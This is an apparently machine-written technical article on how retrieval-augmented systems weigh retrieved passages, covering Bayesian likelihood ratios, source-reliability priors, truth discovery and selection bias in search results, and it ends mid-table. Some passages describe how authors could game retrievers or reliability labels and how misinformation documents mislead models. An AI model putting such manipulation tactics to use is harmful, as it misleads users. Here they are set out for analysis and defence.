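# Selection effects and strategic sources in the weighing of retrieved evidence

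## How a retrieved passage changes a probability

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from a document collection (the corpus) and gives them to a language model along with the question. AI search engines work this way. The passages often disagree and some contain errors, so any such system needs a rule, explicit or not, for how much each passage should change the answer. The textbook rule weights a passage by the reliability of its source.

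That rule is correct if passages reach the reader like random, independent draws from everything people have written on the question. But a ranking program picks search results for their match to the query, some results copy others, and some authors write pages so that readers will find and believe them. A selection effect is a change in what evidence shows that comes from how the evidence reached the reader. A strategic source is an author who chooses what to publish in order to influence the reader. The natural baseline for measuring the error from either is the simple rule, applied to an example small enough to compute by hand.

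### From query to answer

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. Their system combines a retriever, which returns the K passages that score highest for a query, with a generator, which writes an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey of the field, lists a query encoder as a separate component that comes before these two.

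A typical system runs as follows. The encoder turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The retriever compares that vector with the vectors of the documents in the corpus (some retrievers match words instead), ranks the documents by similarity and keeps the top k. The language model then receives the question and the k passages as one input and writes the answer. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, compress all this into

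$$\hat{y} = G(q, R(q, D))$$

where q is the query, D the corpus, R the retriever and G the language model. Neither the source of a document nor its accuracy appears anywhere in the expression.

The 2020 design averaged over the retrieved passages, weighting each by the retriever's probability for it given the query, so a passage counted for more when it matched the question better, whoever wrote it. Most later systems drop this weight. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard system as one that concatenates whatever it retrieves. In its example, a search on vitamin D intake returns a 2010 guideline of 400 international units and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800, and the model gets both with no sign that they conflict. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) likewise describes most standard RAG as treating retrieved passages as exchangeable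 evidence.

The language model then does the weighting, and nobody chose the weights. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicting claims from different kinds of source and found that they ranked sources consistently by credibility, though repeating a claim from a low-ranked source could reverse the preference.

### A passage as testimony

Bayes' rule gives the weight a passage ought to have. Its odds form is the convenient one here. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

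$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the likelihood ratio with medical tests, where it equals the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A test that detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy people has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a positive result raises even odds to 4 to 1.

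A retrieved passage can be treated like the test result, and its author like a witness. Take a question with two possible answers, A and not-A, at even odds before any search. Suppose a document on this question is right with probability 0.8, whichever answer is true. A document then supports A with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false, so one passage in favour of A has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the system retrieves five passages that all support A, multiplying by 4 five times gives odds of 1024 to 1, a probability of about 0.999. This procedure of multiplying the odds by one likelihood ratio per passage is simple reliability weighting.

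The calculation is much older than search engines. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, trace one version, for witnesses who all agree, to Laplace, find another in Boole's treatment of unanimous jurors, and connect both to the Condorcet jury theorem. For n reports in favour and m against they give

$$P(A \mid \text{reports}) = \frac{h}{h + (1-h)\,(q/p)^n\,\big((1-q)/(1-p)\big)^m}$$

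where h is the prior probability of A, p the chance that a source supports A when A is true, and q the chance that it supports A when A is false. Putting in h = 0.5, p = 0.8, q = 0.2, n = 5 and m = 0 returns 1024/1025.

When p and q mirror each other like this, passages for and against cancel one for one, and only the margin counts. Four passages for A and one against leave a net three, hence 64 to 1. So do 103 against 100, which strikes many people as wrong but follows from the assumptions. The result is also very sensitive to the reliability figure:

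| Reliability of each source | Likelihood ratio | Odds after five for A | Odds after four for A, one against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 7.6 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 69 to 1 | 12.7 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1024 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 59,049 to 1 | 729 to 1 |

An error of 0.1 in the estimated reliability changes the final odds by a factor of 15 to almost 60 around the middle of the table. If the prior odds had been 1000 to 1 against A, the same five passages would have brought them only to about even.

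A single reliability number is enough here only because the example makes a source equally accurate under both answers. In another model that Haenni and Hartmann discuss, a source is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and supports A with a fixed probability r regardless of the truth. If 60% of sources are reliable and the rest toss a fair coin (r = 0.5), a source supports A 80% of the time when A is true and 20% when A is false, as before. If the unreliable sources instead lean towards A, with r = 0.9, a source is still right 80% of the time on average at even odds, but the weight of its report now depends on which answer it supports. It supports A with probability 0.96 when A is true and 0.36 when A is false, so the likelihood ratio for a passage supporting A falls from 4 to about 2.7, and five such passages give roughly 135 to 1 instead of 1024 to 1. A passage against A favours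 the opposite answer by 16 to 1.

### What has to hold for 1024 to 1

The figure rests on three assumptions about how the five passages came to exist and came to be on the reader's screen.

- The search step returns passages regardless of which answer they support.
- Given the true answer, the errors of different passages are independent.
- Authors do not write in response to the reader's rule for weighing them.

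The assumption about search is easy to overlook because the calculation leaves out retrieval. The ratio of 4 applies to the observation "this document supports A", but the reader observes "the retriever returned this document, and it supports A". These observations are equally strong evidence only if a document's chance of being among the top five is the same whichever side it takes. If the system would have returned five passages supporting A whether or not A was true, those passages give the reader no evidence about whether A is true.

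Haenni and Hartmann explicitly assume that sources are independent, that there are only two hypotheses, and that all sources are alike, and they concede that these assumptions may look overly idealized. Renooij (2016), in *Evidence Evaluation*, calls it common and naive to combine pieces of evidence as if they were independent. If an article has a likelihood ratio of 4, five copies of it together still have a ratio of 4, not the 1024 that multiplying their ratios would give.

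Haenni and Hartmann's list does not include the search and authorship assumptions. These hardly need stating for a bank of sensors, one of the cases they have in mind, because nobody picks thermometers by whether their readings match a question, and a thermometer does not adjust its reading to suit the formula that uses it. The assumptions are less safe for their legal witnesses, since lawyers choose whom to call. The worry is more direct on the open web, because the 0.8 describes how a kind of page has behaved so far, and an author who learns which pages a system trusts can produce one of that kind.

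### Weights that designers set by hand

Several working systems assign numbers to sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, July 2026) describes a simple one, which gives each type of document a "reliability prior": 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system fetches fifteen candidates by similarity, multiplies each similarity score by the prior and keeps the best five. An AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.9 therefore scores 0.27, and any peer-reviewed paper among the fifteen with a similarity above about 0.28 outranks it.

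The system uses these priors as ranking multipliers, not as probabilities of being right. They determine which five documents reach the language model, but not how the model weighs them. Reading them as reliabilities on a two-answer question would have two consequences that are presumably unintended. A blog's 0.50 would make it worthless as evidence, and 0.30 would give AI-generated text a likelihood ratio of 0.43, so such a page in favour of A would lower the odds of A.

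The test used ten queries and 120 health documents, including ten false or misleading pages written for the study to closely match the test questions. Precision@5, the share of the top five results that are on topic, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, though this doesn't show whether the answers would improve. The share of misleading pages in the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the fifty result slots. It fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

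That is a small effect given how much the set-up favoured the method. All ten misleading pages were labelled "AI-generated" or "user-generated", so the penalty necessarily applied to all of them, as the paper points out. The paper also acknowledges that the priors were chosen by judgement and not checked against any independent measure of credibility, that ten queries are too few for significance tests, and that an adversary aware of the system could avoid the penalty by attaching a high-reliability label to misleading content. Another variant adjusts the priors after each query, but it learns from the correct relevance labels, which a deployed system would not have. It raised the prior for peer-reviewed work to its ceiling of 1.00, which, if treated as a reliability, would let a single paper settle any question.

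Designers have borrowed medicine's hierarchy of evidence to rank sources. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores how well an abstract reports its findings. The system then multiplies that score by a weight for the type of study, from 1.00 for a meta-analysis down to 0.25 for expert opinion. Without the weight, a well-written case report can outscore a poorly reported randomised trial. *Med-R²* (2025) similarly uses nine evidence levels to rerank retrieved documents. These weights have a more established basis than a table drawn up for one experiment, but they still depend on the study design and not on the particular claim.

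### Weights that come from agreement

Setting reliability scores by hand requires someone who already knows which sources are good. The alternative is to infer reliability from the sources themselves. *AuthorityBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models perceive authority, mentions some systems that use pre-assigned scores and others that look at inconsistencies across sources. Database researchers call the inference problem truth discovery. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as jointly estimating how reliable each source is and which value is correct, with majority voting as one of the simplest methods.

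Hwang and colleagues built a RAG system on this idea. It retrieves from each source separately and gets one answer per source. To estimate the sources' reliabilities, it runs a loop over a set of calibration questions. Every source starts with weight 1, so the first round is a plain vote. Each source's reliability is then the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out questions on which it had nothing relevant. The system votes again with these reliabilities as weights, and repeats the process until the weights settle. One of their examples asks when season 8 of the TV series *Shameless* returns. Two sources with true reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.29 give November 2018, and one with 0.86 gives November 2017, which is correct. A plain vote picks 2018, but the weighted vote picks 2017 because the loop had estimated the three reliabilities at 0.26, 0.32 and 0.89.

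The weights are close to Bayesian ones but not identical. The system turns an estimated reliability w into a vote of Nw − 1, where N is the number of possible answers. With two answers, a source at 0.8 gets 0.6 votes and a source at 0.95 gets 0.9, so two sources at 0.8 beat one at 0.95, by 1.2 to 0.9. Multiplying likelihood ratios instead favors the single source, by 19 to 16. The two methods differ only slightly here, but the difference grows as reliabilities approach 1.

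Hwang and colleagues also tried the estimator on real sources. They collected 388 claims by one politician and 104 by another, with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and 244 posts by a breaking-news account on X, which they checked by hand. The system turned each claim into a yes/no question and searched the top 20 Google News results for the answer.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Share of claims actually true |
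|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| Account on X | 0.660 | 0.738 |

This is a good match, with two qualifications. First, PolitiFact selects which claims to check, so 0.165 is the truth rate among the statements it chose and probably understates the politician's overall record. Second, news outlets had covered these claims heavily. The individual verdicts were least accurate for the X account (0.795, against 0.949 and 0.932), which the authors attribute to a lack of corroborating coverage for recent events. They expect problems on specialised topics for the same reason, and they note that a reliable source can become unreliable overnight if someone hacks the account.

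Agreement indicates reliability only if the sources err independently. When most sources share one wrong answer, the opening vote accepts it as true and lowers the estimated reliability of the sources that disagree. The paper tested hostile sources by giving up to seven of nine a reliability of 0.1, and reports that its system held up well while a plain vote deteriorated once there were more than four. This seems surprising, but the false answers may have differed from each other and so split the vote. If so, the result would not carry over to sources that coordinate.

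In *CrEst*, Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score each passage by how close its vector lies to those of the other passages retrieved for the same question, so they need no track record for sources. With the small open model Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy on the question set HotpotQA from 43.0% to 50.0%. With Gemma 7B, the same variant lowered it from 26.6% to 22.6%, though it helped considerably on other sets. Adila, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can fail when more than half the retrieved passages are unreliable, but they regard such cases as rare, citing a 2016 analysis of retrieval systems by Lioma and colleagues that predates RAG. In the example above, all five passages for A would score well because they resemble one another, whatever the reason for the resemblance.

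Wang and colleagues mix the two approaches. When passages conflict on a fact, a language model scores each one for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the rest. The system weights each criterion by how much its scores vary between documents, so a criterion can get a large weight without tracking the truth. Still, on 200 factual conflicts with human judgements, the method picked the right source 82.7% of the time, against 71.2% with equal weights and 53.4% at random. Wang and colleagues warn that the consistency criterion may favour an incorrect majority, and dropping it lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points.

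Whether estimated reliabilities beat a simple majority vote is less settled than these results suggest. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) includes a pilot in which 13 AI agents answered 128 yes/no questions. Majority voting had an accuracy of 0.682. The Dawid–Skene method, a classic way to estimate each observer's error rate from the pattern of answers, scored 0.654, and none of the aggregation methods differed significantly from the vote. The paper excludes the pilot from its main analysis because only two of the agents had received the passage that each question was about, and 128 questions may be too few to detect a modest advantage. Using questions with known answers to find the single best agent, then trusting that agent alone, did clearly better, with an accuracy of 0.826.

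## When the way evidence was selected changes what it proves

The likelihood ratio of 4 per passage, and the resulting figure of 1024 to 1, hold for passages drawn blindly from the corpus. For passages returned by a search, the ratio must also account for their chance of being shown.

Let e stand for what a passage says, H for a hypothesis about the true answer, and s(e, H) for the probability that the system shows a passage with content e if H is true. A passage says e and also reaches the reader with probability P(e | H) × s(e, H). Summing that product over everything the passage might have said gives the probability that the reader sees it at all. Dividing the product by the sum gives the probability of the content among shown passages:

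$$P(e \mid H, \text{shown}) = \frac{P(e \mid H)\, s(e, H)}{\sum_{e'} P(e' \mid H)\, s(e', H)}$$

*Accounting for sample selection in Bayesian analyses* (Hinton, Kim and Davis, 2017) derives the same formula, the likelihood under selection, for astronomers, whose telescopes detect bright objects more easily than faint ones. In one example, a population's brightness has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the instrument misses everything below 85. This excludes only about 7% of the objects, but the ordinary likelihood still gives biased estimates because the detected objects are brighter and less spread out than the population. Dividing each object's likelihood by the probability of clearing the cut removes the bias.

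In the Monty Hall problem, all of the useful evidence comes from how the host selects a door. A prize lies behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is and always opens another door without it, opens door 3. Door 3 would be empty whether the prize was behind door 1 or door 2, so that fact alone favours neither. But the host's choice of door 3 favours door 2. If the prize is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, while if it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others and, say, tosses a coin. The likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of door 2, which therefore has the prize with probability 2/3. If the host has instead forgotten where the prize is, opens door 2 or door 3 at random, and happens to reveal no prize behind door 3, the contestant sees exactly the same thing, but doors 1 and 2 are equally likely, because this host opens door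 3 half the time in either case.

### A retriever that favours one side

Unlike the host in the Monty Hall problem, a retriever has no access to the answer, so its probability of showing a passage depends only on the text. Suppose that, for a given question, it is w times as likely to put a document supporting A into a result slot as a document opposing A. This could happen because the user phrased the question in A's terms, or because pages supporting A use wording that the encoder scores highly.

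With the earlier figures, documents for A make up 0.8 of the corpus if A is true and 0.2 if it is false. The formula gives, for one passage in favour of A,

$$\text{LR}(w) = \frac{0.8w/(0.8w+0.2)}{0.2w/(0.2w+0.8)} = \frac{4(w+4)}{4w+1}$$

At w = 10, pages for A fill about 98% of the slots if A is true and about 71% if A is false. The reader would expect a page for A either way, so it carries little information. A page against A carries more than before, because it was selected despite the preference.

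| Retriever's preference for A (w) | Ratio for A, from a passage for A | Ratio for not-A, from a passage against A | Odds on A after five for | Odds on A after four for, one against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | 4 | 4 | 1024 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.5 | about 24 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 11.7 | about 4.8 to 1 | 1 to 3.4 |
| without limit | 1 | 16 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 16 |

In the third row, four of the five passages support A, but the reader should conclude that A is probably false. Collecting more passages doesn't help, because the correction applies to each one. At w = 4 it multiplies every ratio by 0.47, which comes to about 0.023 over five passages.

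The formula treats each slot as a fresh draw from a large corpus, but in a small corpus even a very partial retriever runs out of pages for the side it favors. Suppose a retriever shows a page against A only when it has no more pages for A. If its five slots all support A, the reader learns only that the corpus contains at least five such pages. This is worth the full 1024 to 1 when only five documents on the question exist, 410 to 1 with six, about 30 to 1 with ten, 2.7 to 1 with twenty, and practically nothing with a hundred. The strength of five agreeing results therefore depends on how many documents the system had to choose from, and search results rarely include that number.

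Nor does the reader usually know w. Suppose she is 90% sure that the retriever is neutral and gives a 10% chance to its showing only A's side, in a corpus with plenty of pages on both. Five passages for A then have a probability of about 0.395 if A is true (0.9 × 0.8⁵ + 0.1) and 0.100 if it is false, for a ratio of 3.9. A suspicion of only 1% already cuts 1024 to about 32. Oddly, one passage against A among the five would restore her confidence. It rules out the one-sided retriever, which leaves the neutral one and the full 64 to 1, so for this reader four out of five is much better evidence for A than five out of five. (The reader who knows that w is 10 draws the opposite lesson from the same dissenting page, because her retriever makes dissent rare without making it impossible.)

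Reading more of the results will not determine w. If A is true, a neutral retriever would show 80% of passages supporting A, but so would a retriever with w = 16 if A is false. *Bayesian Approach to Handling Informative Sampling* (Sikov, 2015) describes the same problem in surveys, where some sampling rules produce a sample that looks exactly like an unselected sample from a shifted population. Survey statisticians can address this because they generally know how likely each sampled person was to be included, but readers of search results don't know how likely each web page was to be shown.

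### When selection can be ignored

If the chance of being shown does not depend on stance, s is the same throughout the formula and cancels. More generally, Sikov notes that the sample and the population have the same distribution when selection probabilities do not depend on the outcome being studied. A retriever can therefore return more recent or long pages without biasing the evidence, as long as those pages do not support one side more than the other.

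The uncorrected answer is sometimes right even when selection depends heavily on stance. Suppose a filter draws one document at random and reads it. It always passes on a document that supports A, and it passes on any other document one time in ten. The preference is again 10, but a reader who receives a document supporting A should still multiply her odds by the original 4.

The reason is that the arrival of a document is now evidence too. The filter passes something on with probability 0.82 if A is true and 0.28 if A is false, so the arrival alone has a likelihood ratio of 2.93. Multiplying this by the content's ratio of 1.37 from the table gives 4. A search engine that always fills its five slots would show five passages whether A is true or false, so each passage has only the ratio of 1.37 from its content.

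Suppose there are 1,000 claims, half of them true, with one document on each, and a filter passes on only supporting documents. If it forwards 400 documents for true claims and 100 for false ones, the odds that a forwarded claim is true are 4 to 1. Now suppose there are 1,000 questions, A is the true answer to half of them, and a search engine with hundreds of documents on each question also returns only pages that support A. It finds a supporting page for all 500 questions where A is true and all 500 where A is false, so the odds that A is true stay even.

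The statistician Donald Rubin gave a precise condition for when the process that causes missing data can be ignored. It applies here if we treat the documents the reader never saw as missing data. She can ignore the selection process if, given what the shown documents say, the probability of this particular pattern of shown and missing documents does not depend on what the missing ones say. The settings of the process must also carry no information about the answer. When the filter passes on its only document, nothing is missing, so the condition holds however strong the filter's preference. When it withholds the document, the condition fails, and a reader who knows that it withheld one should favour not-A by 4 to 1.

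A top-five list fails the condition whenever a document's stance affects its score. Documents enter the list by outranking others, so the probability of retrieving these five then depends on the stances of the other documents in the corpus.

### The dispute over correcting a posterior

Bayesians have disagreed about whether selection ever calls for a correction. Philip Dawid, in a 1994 paper on selection paradoxes, gave the argument that it does not. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, quote its central step, that Bayesian posteriors "are already fully conditioned on the data". If an analyst decides which quantity to estimate after looking at a dataset, the data determine that decision. Someone who already knows the data learns nothing from being told the decision, so the posterior stays the same.

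Dawid found this uncomfortable, because in many problems the Bayesian answer nearly coincides with the unadjusted classical one, which everybody agrees is wrong after selection. He blamed the priors. Conjugate priors, which statisticians like because they produce a posterior of the same mathematical form, typically have what he called an unreasonable determinism property.

*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this property with a drug example. A laboratory tests ten compounds and picks the one with the highest measured activity. True activities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement adds an error with variance 4. The best estimate of a compound's true activity is its measurement divided by 5, so a compound that measures 3 gets an estimate of 0.6. This estimate doesn't depend on how many compounds were tested or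 on whether this one measured highest.

Senn checked this with 1,000 simulated batches of ten compounds. He picked a compound at random from half of the batches and the winner, the compound with the highest measured activity, from the other half. He then fitted a line predicting true activity from measured activity for each group. The slopes were 0.19 and 0.20, compared with a theoretical 0.2. Winners had higher measurements, but a winner and a random compound with the same measurement had the same true activity on average.

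He explains that anyone who can write down such a prior already knows how activity varies across all compounds, which amounts to having measured thousands of them perfectly, so nine more noisy measurements add nothing. The result changes if the compounds belong to a chemical class with an unknown average, because each measurement then provides information about the class and therefore about the other compounds.

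Senn's formula illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the error variance is 0.5, the winner's measurement is 3, and the other compounds' measurements average 1. If the compounds' true activities are independent, the winner's estimated activity is 2, however many others there are. If the compounds all share a single true activity, the estimate is 1.6 with one other compound, about 1.27 with four others, and 1.01 with ninety-nine.

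Senn's later essay, *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), adds a variation that is much closer to a web search. Somebody takes 200 measurements of one drug, splits them at random into ten samples of 20, and reports only the sample with the highest average. Senn says a Bayesian has to take the selection into account in this case. All ten samples measure the same quantity, so the nine unreported ones would have given her information about it.

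*On statistical inference under selection bias* (Mandel and Rinott, 2007) illustrates this distinction with a numerical example. A scientist runs experiments of 20 trials each and consults a statistician only about those with zero or one successes. She brings him an experiment with one success, and he wants a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with probability 0.95. He starts from a uniform prior, which gives an interval of 0.025 to 0.975 before he sees any data.

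If every experiment has a different success rate, as when each tests a different dose, the interval is 0.012 to 0.238, the same as without selection. If the scientist has been repeating one experiment with one success rate and ignoring the runs with two or more successes, the interval is 0.062 to 0.978, and the statistician has learned almost nothing. Of the runs she would bring him, about 95% have exactly one success if the true rate is 0.5, and 69% do if it is 0.1, so a single success barely distinguishes the two rates. Mandel and Rinott prove that the posterior after one success returns to the prior as the number of trials per experiment grows, just as the likelihood ratio for a page in favour of A falls to 1 as w grows.

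Their algebra also explains why the two answers differ. The probability of the data given the parameter and selection is the same in both situations, but selection shifts the prior in only one of them. With many different success rates, the experiments that reach the statistician come disproportionately from low ones, and this shift exactly offsets the correction to the likelihood. With one success rate, selection leaves the prior unchanged, so nothing offsets the correction. In the earlier calculation, the 2.93 for the arrival of a filtered document plays the same part as this shift in the prior. *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints* (Mandel and Rinott, 2009) gives a version of the example in which a drug company publishes only the experiments with few failures.

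Yekutieli (2012), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, generalises the point and answers Dawid. He calls a parameter "random" if selection acts on pairs of parameter and data, and "fixed" if the parameter stays constant and selection acts only on the data. In his example, students' true ability follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their observed ability is true ability plus an error of variance 1. Colleges admit students whose observed ability is above zero.

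A college professor estimating the true ability of a student who scored 1 should say 0.5. A high school teacher should say 0.10 for the same score if her rules require her to predict only from admissible scores, so that she uses a score above zero for every student. According to Yekutieli, Dawid's argument covers only the professor, because selection is an event in the same space as the ability and the score only in the professor's case.

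Yekutieli also recomputes Senn's example, in which two compounds measure 0 and 2. The uncorrected estimate for the winner is 0.4, and treating the true activities as fixed lowers it to 0.164. This seems less convincing than the case of the teacher, because the analyst has both measurements, which is the situation Dawid's argument describes. Yekutieli's number suits someone who cares how her estimates perform over repeated tests of the same two compounds, counting only the tests that the second one wins.

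Part of the disagreement is about what a posterior is for, and it remains unresolved. Rasines and Young simulate a case in which a statistician reports an estimate only if the measurement is positive. The unadjusted intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior, but they contain the true value far too rarely when it is small, including at values that produce a report fairly often. Rasines and Young doubt that one can always tell whether a parameter is fixed or random, and suggest using the corrected posterior to be safe. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) considers the question for adaptive clinical trials, whose plan can change after an early look at the data, and concludes that the answer depends on which universe of trials one imagines the trial to come from.

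Practitioners at Meta often agree with Dawid. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) consider a company that tests many different product changes and launches the ones that do well. They think this company needs a good prior but no selection correction. They think a correction is necessary, however, if the company tests one change repeatedly and then estimates its effect from the tests it passed.

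On 167 real experiments that the company had replicated, using the first result without adjustment gave an average error of 1.280 (in thousandths). Shrinking all results towards a common prior reduced the error to 1.121, and a more flexible version reduced it to 1.012, about a fifth below the unadjusted error. Neither method models selection, so the improvement came from the prior alone.

### Where a factual query belongs

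These arguments were developed for drug trials, exams and telescopes, so applying them to search takes a further step. When someone asks whether A is true, the answer is fixed, and the retriever picks a few of the many documents about it by how well they match the query. This resembles the cases of Senn's single drug with 200 measurements and Mandel and Rinott's scientist who repeats one experiment. In a variant of the exam example that Rasines and Young give, someone at a university estimates the average ability of the whole population from the grades of admitted students, and must correct for selection. A searcher who infers whether A is true from the top five pages is in the same position.

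Dawid argues that the choice of a question adds nothing for someone who has all the data, but a reader of five results doesn't. She has only five passages and the knowledge that a ranking program ranked them above others, and a posterior fully conditioned on this includes s.

A search engine returns results for nearly every query, whether A is true or false and even when it finds no support for A. Selection therefore acts on the documents within each query and leaves the mixture of true and false answers unchanged. This is why the answer can't be treated as a random parameter, even though the engine handles millions of queries with different true answers. Some other systems do select among claims. A monitoring tool that reads one new document per claim and raises an alert when the document supports the claim resembles the filter above, and its user can take the alert at face value. A search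 that can come back empty falls in between, because getting any results is then a little informative.

A correction for selection is only as reliable as the selection rule it assumes. In Yekutieli's simulated example, an analyst reports a measurement of 3.40 only because it passed a threshold of 3.111. Without a correction and with a flat prior, the estimate is 3.40. If the rule was to report large values in either direction, the corrected estimate is 1.88. If the rule was to report only large positive values, it is −2.87, with an interval from −15.41 to 3.91. If the rule admitted only the value actually observed, the likelihood would be flat and the data would provide no information about the true value.

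Someone who assumes the worst about every retriever ends up there as well, and discards good evidence whenever the retriever was neutral. A mild preference has little effect. At w = 1.2, five passages for A still give about 593 to 1 instead of 1024 to 1, which would change few decisions. At w = 4 they give about 24 to 1. If the prior odds were 100 to 1 against A, that would leave A improbable, whereas 1024 to 1 would have made it probable.

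## What a search step selects for

In a real search, the size of w depends on the steps between the question and the five passages. Someone words a query, a retriever scores documents against it, the system keeps the top k, and in many newer systems the model then chooses which results to open. Any of these steps can favour one side of a question, even if nobody intends it.

### What the similarity score rewards

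A dense retriever typically scores a passage by taking the dot product of its vector and the query's vector. A passage scores highly when it covers the same things as the query in similar terms, whether or not it is true. "Zinc shortens colds" and "zinc does not shorten colds" share most of their words, so both can match a question about zinc and colds. The question "How does zinc shorten colds?" presupposes that zinc works, and its closest match is a page that explains the mechanism. People who think zinc works probably write most of those pages. A report of a trial that found no effect contains little about how zinc would shorten colds.

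*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly dense retrievers' scores respond to things other than the answer. The researchers turned labelled facts from Wikipedia into questions and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect, with 250 questions for each comparison. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that put the relevant sentence first, repeated the name from the question, contained only the relevant sentence, or spelled a name exactly as the question did. For a question about when "Seyhun" was born, they scored a passage with that spelling above one that gave the same dates for "Houshang Seyhoun".

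These features often mattered more than whether a document contained the answer. The basic version of one retriever, Contriever, which had never trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages, even gave documents without the answer higher scores on average. Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases in pairs of documents. For a question about the publisher of the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title three times and mentioned mixed reviews, while the other named Ubisoft, the correct answer, in the middle of text about a Nigerian town. The retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in less than 10% of such pairs. Language models that answered from the higher-scoring documents did 34% worse than with no documents at all.

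Fayyaz and colleagues designed these pairs to expose the weakness and tested older open retrievers, so the 10% doesn't estimate how often an ordinary search fails. The biases can favour either answer. They favour A if its supporters write more short pages that repeat the question, which anyone can do on purpose.

### How the question is worded

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested newer retrievers on wording that takes sides. They used about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left- and right-leaning sources on each story, and had a language model write 3,723 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair covered the same story from the same angle, but one leaned left and the other right. In one pair about the US minimum wage, the left-leaning question asks whether a rise is a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning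 one asks whether it would "unfairly distribute job losses".

All six retrievers returned more articles that shared the question's lean, but the differences were small. For each question, Tang and colleagues subtracted the share of left-leaning articles in the top ten from the share of right-leaning ones. The result differed between the two questions in a pair by an average of 0.023 to 0.045, out of a possible 2. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the result by 0.2, so the gap amounts to one replaced article in every four to nine pairs. If every article leaned one way or the other, w would be only about 1.02 to 1.05.

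This gap is probably near the low end for real searches, because the pairs were designed to share a topic and an angle. A search for the benefits of coffee and a search for its dangers differ much more. On questions posted to two political forums on Reddit, the gap for the dense retrievers ranged from 0.024 to 0.062, though some of that reflects different topics. An outlet's political lean is also only a rough guide to which answer its article supports.

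A query's wording can also lower the rank of the right document without favouring either side. Tang and colleagues took patients' questions in mainstream English and added features of African American Language, then searched 112,165 replies from doctors for the one that answered each question. All six retrievers ranked the right reply lower for the rewritten questions.

People often word their queries to fit what they already believe. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that such searches tend to reinforce the belief. Their 21 studies had 9,906 participants and covered subjects including caffeine, nuclear energy, crime rates and bitcoin, according to Price (2025) in *Journal Article*. The effect appeared on both Google and ChatGPT. Leung says in Tulane University's *The silent force behind online echo chambers?*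 (2025) that people sometimes word their queries this way without realising it.

Two of the studies prompted users to correct for their narrow searches, but this didn't enable most of them to do so. These users were like the reader in the earlier calculation who knows that w isn't 1. People did update their beliefs more when they saw broader results on a search engine and a chatbot that Leung and Urminsky had built to test this.

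The question's wording has a second effect after retrieval, because the language model reads the question together with the passages. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, isolated this effect by giving the models documents directly. They wrote three versions of each of 49 health questions with known answers: one that presupposed the truth (consistent), one that asked the question neutrally (neutral), and one that presupposed the opposite (inconsistent). For an effective treatment, the consistent version begins "My doctor told me that" and asks how the treatment works. The inconsistent version mentions hearing that the treatment works, then says "I don't believe that. Right?" For ineffective treatments, they swapped the templates.

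The table gives the share of GPT-4.1's answers that matched the truth on the 27 questions about general health.

| Document supplied | Consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| One accurate document | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| One document with misinformation | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |

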